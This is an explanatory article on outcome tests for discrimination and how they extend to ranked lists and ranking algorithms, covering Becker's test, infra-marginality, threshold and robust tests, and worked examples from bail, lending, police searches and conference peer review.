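# Outcome tests for discrimination in ranked lists and ranking algorithms

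## How outcome tests work and what changes with a ranked list

An outcome test is a statistical test for discrimination. It compares later results, such as loan repayment or job performance, between people from different groups who received the same decision. Newer versions compare people with the same score or neighbouring places in a list. If the people who were only just accepted in one group do better than those who were only just accepted in another, that is evidence that the decision maker set a higher bar for the first group. The economist Gary Becker proposed the idea in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), and researchers have since used it on lending, hiring, publishing and, most of all, policing.

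Becker had yes-or-no decisions in mind. Much selection now happens through ranked lists, such as search results, feeds and suggested contacts, which place some candidates higher than others rather than accepting or rejecting them. An outcome test for lists keeps Becker's reasoning but needs a different definition of who "only just got through".

### What the auditor cannot see

A recruiter searches for job candidates and gets a list of 80 men and 20 women. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show that the counts alone can't establish whether the search is biased. If women make up only 20% of the people with the right skills, a search based on skills alone would return roughly this list.

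An auditor, meaning any party that checks decisions or rankings for bias, can run a benchmark test by comparing groups' selection rates or their places in a list. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates the test's weakness with loans. A bank may approve fewer minority applicants because it is biased or because those applicants are less creditworthy, and the approval rates look the same either way.

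Comparing applicants with the same qualifications works only if the auditor can see everything the decision maker saw, and auditors almost never can. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) gives several reasons. An outsider cannot observe everything that happened in a trainee doctor's hospital interview. Outside auditors rarely get the data that a platform's algorithm uses, and even the platform's own staff may be unable to reconstruct it because, for privacy reasons, companies do not keep all user data. Even when all the data are available, there may be too many variables to find people who match on all of them.

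A recent case comes from peer review at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference where reviewers score each paper and an area chair decides the borderline ones. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 10,416 borderline submissions from 2019 to 2025. At equal reviewer scores, papers without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than papers with one. This gap may reflect favouritism, but the area chair can also read the paper, the full reviews and the authors' reply, which may contain evidence of quality that correlates with prestige.

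### Becker's answer

Becker avoids the problem by asking how the selected people turned out. In his *Nobel Lecture* (1993), he criticised studies of mortgage lending that compared approval rates for minority and white applicants with similar incomes and credit backgrounds. He argued that researchers should instead check whether banks earn more on loans to minority borrowers than on loans to white borrowers. A bank that discriminates will accept a white applicant whose loan is expected to make very little profit but reject a Black applicant with the same expected profit. Its loans to Black borrowers should therefore be more profitable than its loans to white borrowers.

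Suppose the bank lends to white applicants whenever it expects a profit, but to Black applicants only when it expects more than $500. Its least profitable white customers then bring in almost nothing, while its least profitable Black customers bring in about $500, which is also the most profit the bank will forgo to avoid a Black customer. These least profitable borrowers are the marginal candidates, the ones the decision maker was only just willing to select. By comparing their profits, an auditor can recover the two cutoffs without knowing how the bank judged any applicant.

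Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) explain in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* that outcome tests are useful because one observable outcome stands in for a long list of qualifications, many of which can't be observed. They model each outcome as a noisy signal, a random draw in which better-qualified candidates have better odds. A weaker candidate will therefore sometimes have a better outcome than a stronger one, and only averages over many candidates are informative. The outcome must also be the one the decision maker was trying to predict.

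Becker focused on taste-based discrimination, in which a decision maker sacrifices profit or another goal to avoid a group, like an employer who passes over exceptionally qualified minority applicants. In statistical discrimination, the decision maker instead uses group membership to predict the outcome, like an insurer who charges men more because they have more accidents. Both examples come from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), which adds that Becker's own definition did not require ill will and also covered a decision maker who is merely ignorant of a group's "true efficiency". This matters for algorithms because they can underrate a group without any ill will.

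### Why averages mislead

In practice an auditor sees everyone the employer hired but doesn't know which hires were marginal. Comparing the groups' average outcomes instead doesn't work, as Yu and Saint-Jacques show with a small example. An employer can see each candidate's true qualification, here the probability of doing well in the job, and hires everyone at 0.6 or above. The rule is the same for both groups, O and X, which differ only in how their qualifications are spread.

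| Group | Hires at 0.6 | Hires at 0.8 | Hires at 1.0 | Average outcome | Outcome of the marginal hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| X | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| X, with a stronger pool | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.6 |

The average for group O is (2 × 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75, and for group X it is (4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 1.0) / 12 = 0.78. Both groups faced the same bar of 0.6, but a larger share of X's hires are well above it, so an auditor with only the averages would wrongly conclude that X faced a higher bar. If X had a stronger pool, its average would rise to 0.83 even though the employer changed nothing and the marginal hire stayed at 0.6.

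Groups can have different average outcomes even when all candidates face the same fair bar, because the averages include candidates far above it. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Simoiu and colleagues credit Ayres with the first detailed discussion of it, in 2002.

An unfair employer might instead hire from group O at 0.4 and above, but from group X only at 0.8 and above. It would reject candidates from X at 0.4 and 0.6 while hiring equally qualified candidates from O. Its marginal hires would succeed 40% of the time if they were from O and 80% of the time if they were from X, exactly matching the bar for each group.

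Averages can also hide a double standard. In another of Yu and Saint-Jacques' examples, an algorithm underrates everyone in group X by 0.2, so a candidate from X needs a true qualification of 0.8 to pass a nominal cut-off of 0.6. Six candidates from each group pass. Of those from X, three have a true qualification of 0.8 and three have 1.0; of those from O, one has 0.6, one has 0.8 and four have 1.0. Both groups average 0.9, so an auditor who compared only the averages would miss the higher bar for X.

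The gaps in these examples are modest, but they can be larger. Simoiu and colleagues imagine police officers who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time, even though the officers apply the same threshold to everyone. Because a search is a burden rather than a benefit, the lower success rate would look like bias against Black drivers.

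An auditor who cannot find the margin can instead require two imperfect tests to agree, one comparing selection rates and the other comparing outcomes. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) give the example of a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers repay 71% of the time in one group and 64% in the other, so the outcome test alone would suggest that the first group faced a higher bar. But that group also gets loans more often, which does not fit well with a higher bar, so the auditor should draw no conclusion. Gaebler and Goel prove that a group with both a lower selection rate and better outcomes did face a higher bar, provided that the group's share of applicants only rises or only falls as one goes from the least to the most promising applicants.

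They found that the condition roughly held in data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions. It can fail when one group's risks vary much more widely than the other's. Simoiu and colleagues constructed a hypothetical example of this before the theorem existed. Officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% and 44% of those they search. Both tests indicate bias against red drivers. But the officers search blue drivers once their suspicion reaches 25%, and red drivers only once it reaches 30%, so the bias is actually against blue drivers.

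Ibrahim and colleagues applied the combined test to ICLR, tracking accepted and rejected papers by their citations, measures of novelty and disruption, and the venue where rejected papers eventually appeared. Across 27 comparisons, which also covered country and gender, no outcome gap that matched the acceptance gap survived correction for multiple testing. This result doesn't rule out discrimination by the area chairs. The acceptance gap was 3.4 points among papers whose authors were identifiable from a preprint and 0.2 points among the rest, which would make sense if area chairs took a prestigious institution as a sign of quality. If that sign is accurate, marginal papers from both groups turn out equally good and an outcome test finds no gap, even though double-blind review is meant to stop area chairs from judging papers by institution.

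### From one bar to many neighbours

All these cases involve a threshold, even if the auditor cannot see it, but a ranked list has none. The ranker, Roth and colleagues' term for the person or algorithm that orders the candidates, only decides who goes above whom. Yu and Saint-Jacques treat each position in the list as a separate opportunity because viewers start at the top and may stop anywhere, so a candidate is more likely to be seen in a higher position.

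A yes-or-no hiring decision has one margin, between the last person hired and the first person refused, but a ranked list has a margin between each candidate and the next, so a list of 11 people has ten. A marginal candidate in a list is someone the ranker nearly placed below the next candidate.

Suppose a ranker marks women down. A woman then needs better prospects than a man to rank above him, and if the penalty is large enough, women ranked directly below men will do better on average than those men. A fair ranker who sorts by expected outcome would not produce that pattern, since swapping the two would improve the list. Roth and colleagues express the requirement that higher-ranked neighbours do at least as well on average as a set of moment inequalities, which are statements that some average must be at least zero. Here, the average is of the higher neighbour's outcome minus the lower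 neighbour's.

Infra-marginality remains a problem in ranked lists, because an auditor cannot tell whether the third candidate beat the fourth narrowly or easily. Longer lists reduce the problem, since more candidates fall within the same range and the gaps between them shrink. If expected outcomes are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between neighbours is about 0.09 with ten candidates and 0.01 with a hundred.

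### Pointwise and listwise rankings

How much an auditor can compare across lists depends on how the algorithm ranks candidates. People You May Know, a LinkedIn feature, suggests professional contacts. Each time a member opens it, called a query, the algorithm produces a new ranked list. According to Yu and Saint-Jacques, it scores every possible contact by how likely the member and that contact are to connect and then interact, and sorts by the score. The algorithm is pointwise, meaning that it scores each candidate separately, so a score means the same in every query. An auditor who has the scores can therefore pool candidates from many lists and check for predictive parity, the condition that candidates with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group.

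Hospitals in the United States rank the trainee doctors they would like to take on, as part of a national matching programme. These rankings are listwise, which means that only the order within each list is meaningful. Knowing that two doctors each came fourth at different hospitals does not help an auditor compare them, because one hospital may have had far stronger applicants.

Algorithms can also produce listwise rankings, even when they compute scores along the way. Developers often train a ranking algorithm only to get the order right, and the resulting scores have no fixed scale. *Explain then Rank* (2024) explains that this is because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same loss as 103, 102 and 101. *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model*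 (2022) reports that, in experiments on two public datasets, training on order improved the rankings but made the scores markedly worse as predictions.

A recruiter's search results could be ranked pointwise or listwise. The ranking is pointwise if the algorithm gives each candidate a score on a fixed scale, such as the predicted chance of a reply to the recruiter's message. It is listwise if the algorithm learns only who should come above whom. With either kind, an outsider who never sees the scores can compare candidates only within the same list.

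### When the list changes the outcomes

Whether a borrower repays a loan doesn't depend on whether the bank approved it first or fiftieth that day. In a ranked list, a candidate's position can affect both the outcome and whether an auditor observes it. Online, an auditor usually observes an outcome only after an impression, which occurs when the candidate appears on a viewer's screen, so candidates further down than the viewer scrolled usually have no observed outcome. The same profile may well also draw more clicks in first place than in tenth. This position effect, a change in a candidate's outcome caused by the place in the list itself, gives the higher of two neighbours an advantage unrelated to merit.

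Places also determine exposure, the share of viewers' attention that a candidate or group receives. An auditor who requires similar exposure for men and women is running a benchmark test, with the same weakness as counting the 80 men and 20 women in the recruiter's results. *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test. The test measures how strongly a ranking depends on an attribute such as gender or race, and then whether any of that dependence remains after accounting for the features relevant to the task. The paper treats any remaining dependence as direct discrimination. If none remains, it treats the dependence as an influence that runs through those features. The method works whatever model produced the ranking, but it requires the task features. An auditor who lacks them is no better off than one who knows only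 a bank's approval rates.

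## What a failed test shows about a decision maker

Outcome tests for ranked lists are based on the test for yes-or-no decisions, so the same dispute applies to both. Economists disagree about when a difference in outcomes between groups' marginal candidates shows bias, and about what "bias" means when it does.

### What else the decision maker cares about

*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) assumes that the auditor knows exactly how marginal candidates turn out, which real auditors do not. This assumption removes the problem of infra-marginality, but the paper shows that the test can still fail.

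Their main example is a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The outcome is misconduct after release, such as a missed court date or a new crime. The judge sees the defendant's race, r, and other characteristics, v, such as employment and criminal record, and releases the defendant when

E[Δ | r, v] ≤ τ(r, v).

The left side is the average effect of release on misconduct among defendants of that race with those characteristics, or their risk for short. The right side is the judge's cutoff, the most risk the judge will accept. The cutoff is the sum of three terms, τ = c + λ + β. The first, c, is the harm detention does, such as a lost job. The second, λ, is the gap between the true risk and the judge's prediction, and it also includes errors in how the auditor measures misconduct. The third, β, is the judge's taste for or against a group. In the broader of the two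 senses that Canay and colleagues define, a judge is biased against Black defendants if the cutoff is lower for them than for white defendants with the same v.

A hypothetical example shows how the test goes wrong. Let v be the number of months a defendant has been out of work. The judge accepts a risk of up to 50% from an employed defendant, who has a job to lose, and lowers that cutoff by five percentage points for each month of unemployment, regardless of race. Risk starts at 20% for white defendants and 10% for Black defendants, and rises by five percentage points a month for both. The marginal white defendant has therefore been out of work for three months and has a 35% risk, while the marginal Black defendant has been out of work for four months and has a 30% risk. An auditor would conclude that the judge holds Black defendants to a stricter standard, although the cutoff doesn't depend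 on race.

The test can also miss a penalty against Black defendants. Suppose their risk starts at 30% instead, and the judge accepts ten percentage points less risk from them than from white defendants who have been unemployed for the same length of time. The marginal Black defendant has been unemployed for one month and has a risk of 35%, the same as the marginal white defendant, so the judge passes the test.

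Canay and colleagues prove that in this model the gap between marginal outcomes can be positive, negative or zero whether the judge is unbiased or biased in either direction. This holds even when risk and cutoff both change smoothly and steadily with v, and it can hold when unemployment is equally common in each group. It is enough that the cutoff varies with something other than race and that race helps to predict risk.

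The simplest way to restore the test is to require that the cutoff depend only on the judge, the defendant's race, and anything else the auditor can observe and adjust for. Economists call this an extended Roy model, after a 1951 model of how workers choose occupations. Under this model, the gap between marginal outcomes equals the gap between the two cutoffs. But the restriction rules out ordinary behaviour, such as making allowances for family circumstances, reacting to the way a defendant speaks, or misjudging some kinds of defendant more than others. Canay and colleagues find the restriction more believable for loan officers, who have a clear financial goal and detailed records of past borrowers. Even for loan officers, the gap could come from taste, error or cost.

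An auditor can instead assume that race doesn't help predict risk once v is known. If risk also rises with v and the cutoff never rises with v, the test again detects a judge who is stricter with one group at every value of v. The assumption about race is hard to defend when the decision maker has incomplete information.

The remaining option is to change the definition of bias, as David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang did after Canay and colleagues criticised their 2018 study of bail judges. Under their revised definition, a judge is biased if the cutoffs for the marginal white defendant and the marginal Black defendant differ. This definition makes the test valid by construction, but it compares people in different circumstances, so the judge who ignored race in the first example would count as biased.

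### Accurate prediction as the standard

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, replies that the test needs no extended Roy model if the auditor asks a narrower question. Hull asks whether a bail judge, who has a legal mandate to limit misconduct, could be ranking defendants by accurate predictions of misconduct, based on some set of information including race, and applying one cutoff to everyone. If so, the judge's behaviour is consistent with accurate statistical discrimination, and if not, Hull calls it racial bias.

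If a judge predicts risk accurately and releases everyone whose predicted risk is at most t, the defendants at that cutoff have an average risk of t, whatever their race. So if outcomes at the margin differ by race, the judge either predicts risk inaccurately or doesn't apply the same cutoff to everyone. The difference doesn't show whether the cause is dislike of a group, a stereotype, an honest mistake or a goal outside the judge's mandate.

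The two sides disagree about the judges in the unemployment examples. The first judge releases white defendants with a risk of up to 35% and Black defendants with a risk of up to 30%, the same decisions as a judge who set those two cutoffs by race. The second judge's decisions match those of a judge with a single cutoff of 35%. Hull's definition classifies judges by what their decisions amount to, so under it the first judge discriminates and the second does not. Canay and colleagues' definition gives the opposite result because it is based on how a judge treats people with the same employment record.

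Hull objects that this makes the verdict depend on what the auditor includes in v. A judge might forget to ask some useful questions but predict accurately from the answers received and apply one cutoff. Measured against the complete record, that judge's cutoff seems to vary with the missing answers, so the extended Roy model doesn't hold and the test becomes uninformative. Under Hull's definition, the judge passes. That definition seems better when the complaint is that decisions depart from a stated goal, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the judge penalises race among otherwise similar people.

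An auditor can learn more by seeing what happens as a judge releases more people. If misconduct among the marginal defendants of each race rises steadily, the judge's decisions look like accurate predictions of misconduct. The judge then appears to use a single cutoff if marginal outcomes match across races, and separate cutoffs if they don't. If misconduct among marginal defendants doesn't rise, the judge is predicting badly or pursuing some other goal.

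Hull's reading suits algorithms because an algorithm has predictions and a stated target but no animus. If an algorithm selects everyone whose predicted risk is at or below t, the marginal test compares the actual outcomes of people from different groups who scored t, which checks predictive parity at that score. A gap means the score poorly predicts the audited outcome for at least one group, and the auditor needn't speculate about motives.

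An algorithm can fail an outcome test even if nobody built bias into it. Under Hull's standard, group membership is part of the available information, so an algorithm that ignores it can fail because the same feature predicts different outcomes in different groups. Gaebler and Goel describe a bank that, for this reason, underestimates one group's chance of repaying. Developers may also have outcomes only for people selected in the past, which can distort the predictions for everyone else.

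Passing an outcome test proves less than failing one. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) attributed about two-thirds of the gap between white and Black defendants' release rates in New York City to racial discrimination, and found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination. They warn that an outcome test cannot rule out every violation of US anti-discrimination law, because it detects only racial bias. Hull gives a starker example from Texas, where Feigenberg and Miller found that state troopers searched drivers almost at random, given what was on record about them, but searched minority drivers more often. Marginal outcomes were still equal across the groups.

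### Estimating the bar

Auditors rarely know the marginal outcomes that this debate takes for granted. Simoiu and colleagues try to recover the bars from group totals with what they call the threshold test. They built it for police searches, where a lower bar is the harsher treatment, and it assumes that each decision happens in three steps:

1. An officer stops a driver and judges the probability, p, that the driver has contraband. For each race in each department, these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with one parameter for the average and one for the spread.
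2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least t, the bar for that race in that department.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

Any combination of average, spread and bar implies a search rate and a success rate, so estimation means finding the values that best reproduce the recorded rates. But each race in each department has three unknowns and only two recorded rates. With 100 departments and four racial groups, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations.

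Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that each average and each spread combines one term for the race with one term for the department. The curves then have only 206 parameters, and the 400 bars bring the total to 606. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a broad range of plausible values for each unknown and updates them with the data. When a department has few stops, the method also draws on data from the other departments.

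They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Estimated bar for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Searches of Asian drivers succeeded less often than searches of white drivers, so a plain outcome test would indicate discrimination, but the threshold test estimates a similar bar for searching the two groups. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which on its own suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test instead suggests bias against Black drivers, because it estimated a bar of 6% for searching them and 9% for searching white drivers. By its estimates,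 searches of Black drivers succeeded more often because a larger group of them were very likely to have contraband.

As a check, Simoiu and colleagues replaced race with the day of the week and then the season, and found only small differences in the bars. When they counted only searches where officers recorded probable cause, and excluded those likely linked to a driver's probation, the bars rose to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. The direction of the gap therefore looks more dependable than its size.

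*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) objects that the estimates come partly from the starting assumptions and the form of the model. Simoiu and colleagues found the same main results with broader starting ranges, but that doesn't settle whether beta curves are the right shape or whether racial differences follow the same pattern in every department.

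### Requiring two tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel use their robust test only to determine which group faces the higher bar, not to estimate the bars themselves. The test requires a benchmark test and an outcome test to agree.

The test assumes monotonicity, meaning that one group's share of candidates either only rises or only falls as R increases, where R is the true chance of a good outcome given what the decision maker knows. Statisticians call the equivalent condition on the two groups' distributions of R the monotone likelihood ratio property. If both are beta distributions, the property holds exactly when their density curves cross once, which is likely when candidates from both groups are about equally hard to judge.

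Suppose women's share of loan applicants either rises with R or falls with R, and the auditor doesn't know which. If women have both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate than men, the bank must be holding them to a higher bar. If their share rises with R, women are the stronger group, and under an equal or lower bar the bank would approve them at least as often as men. The lower approval rate rules that out. If their share falls with R, the women who got loans under an equal or lower bar would repay no more often than the men who did, and the higher repayment rate rules that out.

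The assumption holds only approximately in real data, so Gaebler and Goel simulated decisions using the risks they had estimated in the four fields where they checked the assumption, varying each group's bar across the full range. When the robust test gave a result, it nearly always identified the right group, while the plain outcome test often pointed to the group that the decision makers had favoured. The robust test was inconclusive more often when the groups had very different average chances of a good outcome, as in law school admissions. In such cases it can detect only large differences between the bars.

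Gaebler and Goel then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination in searches of Black people by 33 agencies and of Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The plain outcome test indicated discrimination against white people, relative to Black people, in about a third of agencies. Gaebler and Goel couldn't check the monotonicity assumption in these records and relied on their finding that it was roughly true in other policing data.

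In the North Carolina data, the benchmark and outcome tests both indicated discrimination against Black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments and against white drivers in one. They conflicted in the other 42, including Raleigh. The threshold test estimated a lower threshold for Black drivers in nearly every department. An auditor who prefers the robust test gives up many of the threshold test's verdicts but relies on weaker assumptions.

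Neither repair settles Hull's disagreement with Canay and colleagues. Both test whether the groups' bars, measured in risk, differ, but neither can show why.

### Two applications from 2026

Ibrahim and colleagues adapted the robust test to examine the prestige gap in acceptances at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They kept only papers whose average score was within half a standard deviation of the score at which acceptance and rejection were equally likely. About a third of the 31,711 submissions qualified, and area chairs accepted just under half of those. These papers were closer to the margin than the full set, but not all of them were on it, since the chance of acceptance rose from 12% at the bottom of the band to 86% at the top.

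Because rejected ICLR papers stay public, the audit could track their citations too. If area chairs set a higher bar for less prestigious institutions, both accepted and rejected papers from those institutions should later be cited more than papers with the same scores from prestigious ones. Instead, they were cited less, by 0.07 standard deviations among accepted papers and about 0.10 among rejected ones. This is evidence against a higher bar, though not strong evidence, because prestige itself attracts citations. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for how widely cited the authors already were, but that may not remove the whole advantage.

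The results by country show why it matters that both tests agree. Accepted papers from outside a group of rich Western countries gained slightly more citations than others with the same scores, so an outcome test alone would have indicated discrimination. But area chairs had accepted such papers slightly more often, so the combined test did not indicate discrimination. The analysis of gender was inconclusive because the main citation comparisons had no usable margin of error.

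The prestige gap is less certain than the main estimates suggest. When Ibrahim and colleagues randomly reshuffled the prestige labels within each year, gaps at least as large as the real one appeared in 27% of trials. The evidence is stronger for the 2026 cohort, which they collected only after registering their plan. Among its 5,486 borderline papers the gap was 2.8 percentage points, and reshuffling produced a gap at least that large in only 3.3% of trials. Those papers have not had time to gather citations, so the outcome half of the test cannot be run on them yet.

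*The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) adapts the threshold test to compare police stops in daylight and darkness. Officers find it harder to see a pedestrian's race after dark, so a change in their decisions around sunset may reveal bias. Earlier researchers estimated the thresholds separately for day and night. Yuan and Ye found that this produces very different risk distributions for the same racial group, although the people on the street should be much the same before and after sunset. Their version uses one risk distribution per group for both periods and requires the threshold for a stop to be no higher at night than by day.

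Yuan and Ye compared the two versions on simulated data for 50 police precincts and two racial groups. The new version flagged more of the biased precincts and no unbiased ones, but it estimated the bars less accurately than the standard test did. They argue that the standard test was overfitting. The comparison favours their method because they generated the data with the same risk distributions by day and night and lower bars at night, as the method assumes.

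Yuan and Ye also ran the method on 146,491 stops made around twilight in New York City between 2008 and 2012. The overall pattern matched earlier work, with lower bars for minority pedestrians than for white ones. They report finding additional disparities but don't say how many. They also argue that lower bars at night imply smaller gaps between groups, which doesn't follow. If bars of 50% and 40% by day became 45% and 20% at night, both would fall but the gap would grow from 10 points to 25.

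### What a ranked version would need

The robust test can give a false verdict on search results if an auditor treats a place on the first page as a yes-or-no decision and pools many searches. Suppose one search has 80 women and 20 men and shows 30 of these 100 people on the first page, while another has 20 women and 80 men and shows 70. In both searches, women's and men's chances of a good outcome are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the ranker sorts everyone by those chances without regard to gender.

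Across the two searches, the ranker shows 38 of 100 women and 62 of 100 men. The women shown succeed about 78% of the time and the men about 67%. The benchmark and outcome tests both indicate that women faced a higher bar, and the monotonicity assumption holds fully. Yet the ranker treated everyone alike, and the gap arose because women were more common in the search with fewer places. The robust test assumes one bar per group, but here the bar depends on the search.

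A ranked version would therefore have to compare candidates within each list or model how the bar changes between lists. The monotonicity assumption would have to hold among candidates in the same search. The test would also need a proof that a comparable benchmark for rankings, such as how often women rank above men, gives the same guarantee when combined with neighbours' outcomes.

A ranked threshold test would estimate a penalty instead of a threshold. The penalty is how much better a woman's prospects must be than a man's before the ranker places her above him. The test would need a model of the prospects of everyone in the pool, including candidates ranked too low for anyone to see. It would also need some assumption linking one search to another, as the race and department terms do for police stops. Either version would also need outcomes that don't depend on a candidate's place in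 the list.

The papers that introduced these two repairs, and both 2026 applications, deal only with yes-or-no decisions. Gaebler and Goel's suggestions for further work don't include a ranked version.

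## Testing for bias when the auditor sees only the ranking

An auditor who compares candidates only within the same list doesn't need a threshold that applies across searches. Roth and colleagues built their 2021 outcome test on this idea. The auditor needs the order of each list and every candidate's group and outcome, but not the scores or qualifications behind the order.

### An unbiased ranker

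For each query, the ranker receives J candidates, along with each one's group and other characteristics, such as work experience. It orders them from rank 1 at the top to rank J at the bottom, and the outcomes occur afterward. In the basic model, a candidate's rank doesn't affect the outcome, though an auditor who has measured such an effect can correct for it before running the test. The model also covers only the candidates the ranker receives, so the test can't detect a filter that removed women before the ranking.

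Roth and colleagues call the ranker unbiased if the chosen order maximises

E[w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + w_J Y_J | I].

Here Y₁ is the outcome of whoever gets rank 1, Y₂ the outcome of whoever gets rank 2, and so on, and I is everything the ranker knows about the candidates. The weights w are positive and get smaller with each rank, so a good outcome counts more near the top. A ranker with this goal sorts candidates by expected outcome, because if someone with an expected outcome of 0.4 were ranked above someone with 0.6, swapping them would raise the total.

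The candidates' groups are part of I but don't enter the sum. An unbiased ranker may therefore use gender to predict outcomes, as in statistical discrimination, but must count a woman's success as much as a man's. A ranker biased against women acts as if each woman's outcome were lower by some penalty, τ. A human ranker's penalty could come from dislike. An algorithm will behave in much the same way if its training data understate women's outcomes by τ.

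The auditor only has to know that the weights decrease down the list, not what they are, so the definition covers many goals. For example, a feed might be designed to maximize total clicks. If each step down the list divides a post's clicks by the same factor, total clicks are a weighted sum of the posts' Y values, where Y is the number of clicks a post would have received in first place and the weights shrink by that factor at each step.

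Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a common measure of search quality, also fits. It starts from the discounted cumulative gain, or DCG:

DCG = Y₁/log₂(2) + Y₂/log₂(3) + Y₃/log₂(4) + …

The weights are therefore 1, 0.63, 0.5 and so on. NDCG divides the DCG by the highest DCG that any ordering of the same candidates could reach. If the first and third of three results are relevant and the second isn't, the DCG is 1.5, the highest possible DCG is 1.63, and the NDCG is 0.92. Roth and colleagues, who mistakenly expand the N as "Net", use NDCG in their model by dividing every outcome by the highest possible DCG.

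An auditor of a ranker that maximises NDCG has to do the same division by the list's best possible score, because it can change which order is best. In one example, candidates A and C both succeed half the time and otherwise both fail, while B succeeds 45% of the time and only when the other two fail. A succeeds only in lists with two successes, where the best possible score is 1.63, so A's success is worth only 0.61 and its expected outcome is 0.31. B's expected outcome stays at 0.45 because the best possible score is 1 when only B succeeds, so B should rank first. An auditor who used the undivided outcomes would see that A succeeds more often than the higher-ranked B and wrongly conclude that the ranker had made a mistake.

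### The swap

A list's group pattern is the order in which groups appear down the list, such as woman, man, man. An alternative rule copies the ranker's order except in lists with a given pattern g, where it swaps the candidates at ranks a and b, with a above b. The ranker could have followed this rule, since the rule uses only the groups and the ranker's own order. If the ranker's order was already the best available, the alternative can't do better on average.

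In a list with pattern g, the two candidates originally contribute w_a Y_a + w_b Y_b to the total. After the swap they contribute w_a Y_b + w_b Y_a. Everything else cancels, so the ranker's order beats the alternative on average by

P(G = g) × (w_a − w_b) × E[Y_a − Y_b | G = g].

The first factor is how often the pattern occurs and the second is the difference between the two weights. Both are positive. For the ranker's order to be at least as good as the alternative, the third factor can't be negative:

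E[Y_a − Y_b | G = g] ≥ 0.

This must hold for every pair of ranks and every pattern that occurs. If each list contains one man and one woman, those ranked first must do at least as well on average as those ranked second, both in lists with the man first and in lists with the woman first. If this fails in lists with the man first, the ranker could have improved those lists by moving the women up.

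The requirement also applies to two women or two men. Those comparisons don't measure bias between groups, but they help to interpret a failure, because a ranker can sort badly for reasons unrelated to group. One possible reason is that developers usually train ranking algorithms on a stand-in for NDCG, which is awkward to maximise directly. Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011), in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods*, showed that several common stand-ins are inconsistent with NDCG, so an algorithm can do as well as possible on one of them without producing the best order by NDCG. If lower-ranked women also outperform the women directly above them, poor sorting is a likelier explanation than a penalty on one group.

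### A penalty the test misses

A small example shows how much bias can go undetected. Each list has one man and one woman. The man's expected outcome is always 0.5. The woman's is 0.3, 0.55 or 0.8 with equal probability, and the ranker can see which.

| Penalty on women | Women ranked first | Man's average lead when he is first | Woman's average lead when she is first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
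| None | 0.55 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.175 | Pass |
| 0.1 | 0.8 only | 0.075 | 0.3 | Pass |
| 0.35 | None | −0.05 | No such lists | Fail |

With a penalty of 0.1, the ranker scores a woman whose expected outcome is 0.55 as 0.45 and puts her below the man. A third of all women lose first place because of the penalty. The test doesn't detect this, because the women ranked below men now include both women at 0.3 and women at 0.55. Their average is 0.425, which is still 0.075 below the average for the men above them.

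A penalty of 0.35 pushes even the women at 0.8 below the man. Every woman is now ranked second, and the women average 0.55, which is 0.05 higher than the men ranked above them. With NDCG's weights of 1 and 0.63, swapping every pair would raise the average total from 0.847 to 0.865.

Any penalty between 0.05 and 0.3 has the same effect as the penalty of 0.1, so the auditor misses all of them. This is a case of infra-marginality, because the ranker had good reason to put the women at 0.3 second, and their poor outcomes hide the treatment of the women at 0.55. The auditor also misses penalties below 0.05, but those don't change anyone's place.

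### Why no other test does better

The row for the penalty of 0.1 still looks suspicious, because women who come first lead by 0.3 and men who come first lead by only 0.075. An auditor might want to treat that imbalance as evidence of bias.

These data aren't evidence of bias, because a ranker with no penalty could also have produced them. This second ranker can identify the 0.8 women but can't distinguish the 0.55 women from the 0.3 women. It ranks the 0.8 women above the man and the other women, whose average expected outcome is 0.425, below him. Its lists and outcomes match those of the biased ranker exactly, so no calculation from order, group and outcome could distinguish the two rankers.

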